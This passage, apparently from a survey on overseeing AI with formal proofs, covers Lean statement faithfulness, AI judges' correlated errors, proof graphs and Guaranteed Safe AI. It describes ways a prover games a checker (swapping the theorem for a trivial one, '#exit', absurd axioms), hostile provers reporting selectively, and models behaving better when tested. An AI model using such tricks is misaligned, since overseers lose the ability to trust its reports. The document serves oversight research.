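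The students sometimes missed an unfaithful translation because Lean had proved it and the step had turned green. Translation errors matter most in incorrect steps, and the system mistranslated 22 of 117 of those but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often it had silently fixed a small mistake so that the code would compile. The students knew exactly what they had meant, whereas an overseer may be reading about an unfamiliar subject.

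People who can read Lean also disagree when they judge translations into it. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked AI systems to translate 227 textbook statements and had three reviewers independently score some of the results. On 69 translations that an AI judge had rejected, each pair of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time.

In one translation, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean gives a matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. The reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In two other cases, most reviewers approved a translation that Lean then showed to be wrong, once because it had dropped the condition a ≤ b.

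Provers and human reviewers also tend to catch different mistakes. *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of formal specifications of what programs should do, had a reviewer with Lean experience read 300 problems without AI help, and also tried to prove theorems about the same specifications. It found specification errors in 14 problems, but the reviewer and the proof attempts both caught the error in only three.

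No author in these experiments was trying to hide a mistake from the reader, so we can infer little from the error rates about a hostile prover that writes its own statements.

### How well AI systems judge formal statements

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, tested AI judges on 197 cases from 18 real Lean projects, including PFR, Carleson and Fermat's Last Theorem. Each case paired a mathematical claim with its Lean version and the project definitions behind it, and 110 of the Lean versions did not match the claim. The researchers tried a short prompt and a longer one that asked for a structured comparison. These are some of the results:

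| Judge | Prompt | Correct verdicts | Mismatches caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Short | 83% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Structured | 75% | 93% | 72% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Structured | 78% | 76% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Short | 61% | 43% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Short | 49% | 21% | 71% |

The last two columns leave out cases in which the judge gave no clear verdict. The smallest model did worse than calling every case a mismatch, which would have been right 56% of the time. Even the best judge missed about a fifth of the mismatches with the short prompt. These figures may overstate its performance, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference answers and a person reviewed only the cases Astra was unsure about.

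Some mismatches were hard to spot. One Lean theorem was about a sequence of random amounts, each of which should average zero given everything before it. But a definition also required each amount to be determined by what came before it. An amount that is already determined and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only sequences of zeros. The project's developers had already corrected the error when Qiu and colleagues found it by searching the project's history.

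A judge can also be weaker than the author it is judging. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. Two other AI models reviewed the rejections and classified only four as real errors. GPT-5.2 had often rejected a correct statement because it was written in an unusual way. It gave two essentially identical translations scores of 10 and 2.

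This pattern would appear even if the judge had been equally reliable throughout. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong statements and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are wrong, it raises 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 79% of its alarms are right. If only 10 are wrong, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so 8% of them are right.

An overseer would then read 108 statements instead of 1,000 to find nine mistakes, and the judge would still have missed one. But someone who meets eleven false alarms for each real mistake may well stop taking the alarms seriously. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newer models, so its miss rate on them is unknown.

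### Whether a second AI system can share the reading

AI judges do not make independent mistakes, so two judges that each miss 20% of wrong statements would both miss more than the 4% expected if their mistakes were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers, a different task from judging Lean statements. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

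The formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) estimates how many independent judges a group of n is equivalent to when the average correlation between them is ρ. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker, open models to six leading ones doubled the group's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of the three leading models.

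Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between ordinary language models and models built for judging.

The evidence on Lean statements is similar. In Zhang and colleagues' study, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge removed only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had approved. Repeated review by the same system is no better. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on statistical learning theory, three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

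A second AI system is more useful when it produces evidence that Lean can check. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) covers problems with one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to such a problem, the formal statement must be wrong. This test found 225 wrong statements, 17 of which two AI judges had both called faithful. Both judges reversed all 17 verdicts when the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two answers.

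*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) describes a tool that gives human reviewers similar evidence. One example is the function `clamp`, which moves a number x into the range from `lo` to `hi`, and a theorem that the result is never above `hi` if `lo ≤ hi`. A reviewer who wonders whether that condition is necessary can ask the tool to drop it. The tool finds that with `lo` = 1, `hi` = 0 and x = 1, the result is 1, which is above `hi`. In tests on 1,527 statements, 88% to 96% of those the tool flagged were unfaithful.

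An overseer can ask any AI system, including one stronger than the author, for evidence that a statement is false, without trusting the system. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculation, and the Lean kernel can check a disproof.

### How new definitions add to the reading

The amount an overseer must read grows with the number of new definitions the statement depends on, not with the length of the proof. The overseer needs to read a definition shared by several theorems only once, so a second theorem in the same theory adds much less reading than the first.

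In 195 of Qiu and colleagues' 197 cases, the median number of project declarations needed to interpret a statement was 10, and the largest was 425. The other two cases, from the Equational Theories Project, had more than 4,700, presumably because they included the project's 4,694 laws. Those laws all have the same form, so a count of declarations can greatly overstate the work of checking a statement. Tools can also reduce the number of declarations people need to check. For example, the main theorem of the Brownian motion project depends on 227 declarations, and a program called Lean Compass selects 14 of them for review.

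The risk of misreading definitions adds up, as it does for unproved lemmas. A 2% chance of misjudging each of 10 definitions could mean a 20% chance of misjudging at least one, and some new theories need far more than 10. At an assumed one line a minute, the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups would take about 93 hours to read once.

Reviewers may have to repeat some of this work when definitions change. In Che and colleagues' example, a function called `score` uses `clamp` to keep a number between 0 and 100. Rewriting `clamp` changes a definition that every theorem about `score` depends on, even though those theorems never mention `clamp`. ProofPatch records the exact definitions each review depends on and requests a new review when any of them changes in substance. Over 229 pairs of successive Mathlib versions, it marked 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews (about 0.9%)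 to be redone. A new project whose agents are still revising its basic definitions would probably need many more repeat reviews.

The tool can also lock a statement or definition so that nobody can change it without the reviewer noticing. In 344 runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through. The lock is useful only if someone has first read what it protects.

### Who vouched for the large proofs of 2026

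Each of these proofs came from an AI system, but the formal statements had different origins:

| Theorem | Source of the Lean statement | Who had checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations | Formal Conjectures | That project's reviewers |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line written by people | Buzzard ran comparator on it |
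| Classification of finite simple groups | Tau Ceti, a library written by AI | Nobody that Buzzard knew of |

Someone who accepts the first two theorems without reading Lean is trusting the people who reviewed the statements. That trust is reasonable, because the reviewers worked independently of the proof and many others have had the chance to find mistakes. But it means these cases do not show a weak overseer working alone.

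The classification is closer to what a weak overseer would face if an AI system developed a new theory. The strongest evidence for its definitions is still the proof itself.

### True theorems that are not the one needed

The inequality above covers only the risk of accepting a false claim. A prover can also satisfy the checker with a true theorem that is of no use to the overseer. In the crudest version, it replaces the theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes the training of an AI prover, illustrates three ways to cheat on a competition problem:

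- Replace the theorem with the statement that true is equivalent to true, keeping the original name.
- Put the command `#exit` before the theorem, so that Lean never reads it.
- Add an absurd axiom and derive the theorem from that.

Each file can compile without an error, but Comparator would reject all three because the theorem is different or missing or the proof uses a forbidden axiom.

Comparator does not help a reader who assumes that the Lean theorem matches a paper's headline. One OpenAI paper from October 2026 constructs an unusual infinite group and requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional. According to Qiu and colleagues, the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI discloses this in its notes, but someone who sees only that the paper "has a Lean proof" will not know.

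An overseer can avoid most of these problems by writing the statement before the prover starts, but only if the overseer knows exactly what to ask. For example, someone who needs to write 1,001 as a sum of three primes might ask for Vinogradov's theorem and overlook the words "sufficiently large". A hostile prover could also report only the true theorems that encourage a bad decision. Lean can verify each theorem, but the overseer still has to judge whether together they give a fair picture.

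### Knowing that a theorem holds but not why

After the Riemann announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge did have a prose version of the proof. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore 2026).

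Some people think this falls short of a proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for producing proofs, especially for being first, and more for explaining and refereeing them. He ranked three AI-assisted results, all announced on the same day, by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Lean-only Riemann proof last.

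Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. An unexplained theorem can still be useful for these purposes. People combined the Riemann proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors, and comparator accepted the result. They did not need to understand the 17 million lines to do this.

This may be enough for an overseer deciding whether to rely on a result, but understanding also helps people notice when a statement is wrong. Tao caught the mistake in the work on Erdős problem 392 because he knew which lemmas the proof should have used. One student using *LeanSide* read the comments in the code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides were zero. An overseer who has no idea why a theorem should hold cannot make this kind of check and can only read the statement and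 test it.

### Too few expert reviewers

Formalization still needs expert readers, but it changes what they need to know. If Liehr and colleagues are right that learning to read Lean is much quicker than learning to write it, the number of qualified readers could grow quickly. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers disagreed with one another, which suggests that important statements will need more than one qualified reader.

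Software can also reduce what experts have to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a system in which one stage proposes specific errors in a solution and another checks whether each error is real. The idea is that checking a suspected error can be easier than finding one. When limited to wrongly rejecting 5% of valid solutions, the system removed 52% of the invalid ones on one set of problems and 34% on another. After additional training, it removed 83% and 41%. Experts still had to read the remaining solutions, and such a filter would work less well if whoever wrote the solutions had learned to avoid the errors it looks for.

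### True claims that nobody can feasibly prove

Some true claims have no formal proof short enough to write or check. For example, an AI system may report the result of a calculation that takes a quadrillion steps, and a direct formal proof might have to record every step. A weak overseer then has to leave the question open, because a claim without a proof may still be true. The overseer also cannot tell whether a prover has found a proof and is withholding it.

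Interactive proofs can sometimes help a weak overseer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a method for checking the result of a long computation without repeating it. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI system, questions it, then restores the snapshot and continues differently from the same point. After some one-time preparation, the verifier's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, which can be far shorter than the computation. An honest prover needs only a fixed multiple of the time the computation takes.

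The method requires the verifier to control the machine on which the prover runs, so it would not work with a system that somebody else operates. The researchers have tried it only in a preliminary experiment on recognizing handwritten digits. It checks only that the prover carried out the specified computation correctly, so the overseer still has to decide whether that computation was the right one.

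## Proof graphs for arguments outside mathematics

Arguments about software, medicine or the safety of an AI system usually depend on facts about the world. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from such facts, but not that the facts are true. A proof graph can still mark which nodes need evidence instead of a proof.

### A safety argument as a graph

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent reads donor records, queries a database and sends emails. The charity has told the agent not to disclose confidential information. The paper points out that this instruction is only text that the model takes into account when it runs, so it doesn't make a leak impossible.

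Testing also doesn't show that the agent will never leak data. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests that are a random sample of real use, its true leak rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. That bound doesn't apply to an outsider who is trying to extract the data, because such attempts are not a random sample of real use.

Nobody knows how to prove much about the agent itself, but the charity could route every email through a small program, a gate, that sends messages only to addresses on a staff list:

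```
def gate (staff : List String) (addr msg : String) : Option String :=
  if addr ∈ staff then some msg else none

theorem gate_ok (staff : List String) (addr msg out : String)
    (h : gate staff addr msg = some out) : addr ∈ staff := by
  by_cases hm : addr ∈ staff
  · exact hm
  · simp [gate, hm] at h

theorem no_leak (staff : List String) (Employee : String → Prop)
    (listed : ∀ a ∈ staff, Employee a) (addr msg out : String)
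    (h : gate staff addr msg = some out) : Employee addr :=
  listed addr (gate_ok staff addr msg out h)
```

The theorem `gate_ok` shows that if the gate sends a message, the address is on the list. The theorem `no_leak` adds the assumption `listed`, that every address on the list belongs to an employee, and concludes that only employees receive messages. The whole safety argument has more nodes than these two theorems:

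| Node | Kind | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate sends messages only to listed addresses | Mathematical | Lean's kernel |
| "Only employees receive the agent's emails" is what the charity means by confidentiality | Specification | The charity, perhaps with a lawyer |
| Every listed address belongs to an employee | Empirical | Someone with the staff records |
| The agent has no way to send information except through the gate | Empirical | Someone who inspects its permissions and network access |
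| The server runs this gate, and not an altered copy | Empirical | Someone who inspects the server |

The specification in the second row is questionable. It would let the agent email every donor's bank details to the entire staff.

The last two rows do not appear in the Lean code, so `#print axioms` would not list them. Somebody has to think of them and add them to the graph. Lean does not constrain the meaning of `Employee` either, because the theorem holds for any property of addresses.

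Doubts about these premises add up just as doubts about informal lemmas do. But unlike an informal lemma, which can turn green once somebody formalizes its proof, an empirical premise can never turn green. It can also become false, as the third row does when an employee leaves the charity and nobody updates the list.

### Blueprints for scientific claims

In May 2026 a computer scientist proposed extending blueprints to research in general. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made plausible papers cheap to produce while checking them remains expensive. Part of the expense is that a paper turns a network of claims and evidence into continuous prose, and each reviewer has to reconstruct the network. Ma wants authors to record it once, in a graph with seven types of node:

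| Node | What it contains | Possible statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A proposition that the author defends | Draft, stated, supported |
| Evidence | An observation, a measurement or a citation | Missing, cited, verified |
| Assumption | A proposition that the author takes as given | Given, questioned |
| Definition | The meaning of a term | Draft, stated |
| Question | Something unresolved | Open, answered |
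| Risk | An objection to a particular claim | Noted, addressed, accepted |
| Synthesis | Prose that combines several premises | Draft, stated |

Five types of edge connect the nodes. One node can support, expand or contradict another, or address a risk or question, and a general "relates" edge covers looser connections.

Synthesis nodes are for premises that support a conclusion only in combination. For example, Ma's own paper argues that AI has upset peer review because writing a paper used to take a lot of work, writing one now takes little, and checking one still takes a lot. Separate "supports" edges would wrongly present these premises as independent reasons, so a reader would expect the conclusion to survive the loss of one. The distinction between joint and independent premises also mattered in prover–estimator debate.

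Unlike a green proof in leanblueprint, the status "supported" in Ma's system means only that the author considers the claim settled. A reviewer who disagrees attaches a risk node, and the author answers it or changes the status. About a dozen automatic rules warn of problems such as a "supported" claim with nothing supporting it or claims that support each other in a circle. The rules cannot detect a weak argument, and Ma accepts that an author could hide the difficult part of such an argument inside a single large node. An AI system could also generate a plausible graph as easily as a plausible paper.

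Ma has built a prototype, with a visual editor for people and a command-line version for AI agents, and has drawn a graph of the paper itself. Whether such graphs save reviewers time is untested. Ma suggests measuring how long the graphs take to write and whether reviewers find more errors with a graph than with prose.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal aims to bring the physical world into the formal argument. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems in critical uses to come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It would rest on three components:

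- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

A world model would let a verifier prove things about outcomes, such as whether anyone comes to harm, and not only about the system's outputs, such as where the charity's agent sends email.

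Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. World models range from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would capture everything that people might want in every context. The gate's specification is close to level 3, a hand-written rule for one limited property.

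The guarantee holds only inside the world model, so the model's accuracy is an empirical premise. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. The guarantee is therefore most useful over short periods, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

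They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a fair reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model, but it doesn't follow that people could audit such a model. The AI system's own model might be a neural network at level 1. Accurate predictions would not guarantee safety either, because errors elsewhere in the system, from its observations to its planning, can still lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that are learned from data and open to formal analysis, but it is a research vision.

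The largest attempt to build the programme's tools is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part meant to develop specialized AI systems, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the original toolkit was for controlling physical systems, and the new one would also cover software, hardware and "more informal knowledge". Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme has since moved its applications mainly to cybersecurity, and *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use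 to produce verified artifacts.

### The dispute over modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in a long 2024 critique that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbols for biology or human behaviour. His example was a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. He thought that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

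Dickson's objection about trust also applies to the charity's gate. Anyone might be able to check a proof about a machine without being able to check that the proof describes the machine in front of them.

Dickson took advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI to be promising a failure rate of zero, and Martinez Suñe answered that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Ammann (2025), a co-author of the original paper, added in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

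Ammann's main reply is that a model can be vague and still be right. A model that only keeps a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a liquid with a boiling point of 100 won't boil. Formal methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, which requires modelling tiny patches of cell membrane rather than a whole body. The test would wrongly block some useful gene therapies. If the real system departs from the model, a monitor would switch to a simpler backup.

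This replaces an impossible simulation with the specific biological premise that a virus is harmless if its proteins cannot get it into a cell. Biologists could examine that premise, but they would also have to trust the modelling of each protein.

Steve Omohundro, another author, replied that he had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would compile a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes only those. This design, the same as the charity's gate, makes the proof easy and leaves the biological judgments to the board.

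Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper took shape and turned down coauthorship, was unconvinced. He supports formal verification as an addition to current practice, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he said many papers on it substantially overclaim. He replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations were feasible, and called the programme "vaporware". He thought monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Other commenters replied that the paper was less than a year old.

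His objection to monitoring is too strong, because when a guarantee depends on a model, there is good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. He has a better case on usefulness. An approximation that allows every outcome is sound but proves nothing, and only working examples can show whether researchers can find approximations tight enough for hard problems. Ammann expected AI to help build tight approximations. The strongest examples since then come from software, where the system being modeled is a computer.

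### Software that AI systems have verified

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The following month, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal.

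These projects verify machine code, which answers a small part of Dickson's objection about trust. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that people then need not assume the compiler is free of bugs. They still have to assume that the processor matches the model. Anthropic's proofs model a RISC-V processor, whereas Leip's project covers x86, which is much more widely used.

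A specification is easiest to trust when its authors did not have to invent it. Anthropic took its specification mostly from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and show that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This property means much the same thing for every program, so it is hard to specify incorrectly, but a compression program that always returned an empty file could satisfy it.

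Ruling out wrong answers requires a more demanding specification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports Claude's proof that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows the published standard. An older program can also serve as the specification for a new one. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Aristotle proved a faster version of a C library for large numbers equivalent to the original.

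The Signal proof needed more new text. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and the provers had to prove the approved versions. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor works. Reading those lines at one a minute would take about 433 hours, more than four times as long as reading the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

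Many important rules have never been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect these errors. Nobody can prove that a program follows such a rule until someone states it.

### When an AI system writes the specification

Programs have a much worse record when AI writes their specifications from a plain description. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system in which a model writes programs for simple coding tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In one set, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs (99.1%). But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate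 specification. The prompt had not asked for such guarantees, so the figures mainly show that a program can be "verified" without any check that its results are correct.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires each program to come with a proof about a named specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs in one collection and 15% in another failed hidden tests. Some failures may have other causes, such as faulty tests, but a weak specification alone can cause them. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but a condition called `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result be at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that returns 0 satisfies this condition.

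Running examples can expose this, since a good specification should reject 0 as the answer. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems turn requirements into specifications, found that such checks catch errors that AI judges miss. *VerusEval* (2026) instead uses the verifier to check by proof whether an AI-written specification is at least as strong as a trusted one and no stronger than necessary. The proofs cover every input, but people who already have a trusted specification seldom need another, so this method is mainly useful for measuring AI systems.

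A good specification also needs protection. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that treats the specification as fixed and checks that the AI has not changed it or taken a shortcut that makes the proof empty. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that AI-written formal models are excellent for finding bugs, but that the difficult work has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

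### An AI-written research argument

Suppose an AI system writes a long report arguing that a new AI model is safe to release. Many parts of it could be in Lean today:

| Part of the argument | What Lean could check | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics from safety tests | That the stated bound follows if the tests are a random sample | Whether the tests resemble real use |
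| Code that analysed the results | That the code computes what its specification requires | Whether the data are genuine and the specification is the right one |
| Controls such as a gate | That the control never permits a forbidden action | Whether the list of forbidden actions is complete, and whether the model can bypass the control |
| The final conclusion | That it follows from the stated premises | Whether the premises are true and the conclusion means "safe" |

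A model might recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as a reason why test results alone cannot support strong guarantees. If a model behaves differently under test, the premise that the tests are a random sample is false, even though every calculation based on it is correct.

Scientific evidence also rarely guarantees a conclusion. A trial can make it likely that a drug works, but an author who wants a Lean proof has to add a premise such as "if the trial succeeds, the drug works", which doesn't always hold. Stating probabilities and letting Lean check the arithmetic is more honest. Someone who knows the field must then defend each probability, which a prover can't test by searching for a counterexample.

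Translating such a report into a graph could still save reviewers a lot of work. They could skip the derivations and concentrate on the empirical premises, some of which take only local knowledge to check. A charity's office manager can check the staff list without understanding the AI agent or Lean. Premises the report omits are much harder to deal with. In a complete formal proof, an unstated lemma causes an error because Lean cannot finish the step that needs it. But `no_leak` compiles without any mention of the agent's other routes to the internet, and a reviewer has to know something about computers to ask about them.
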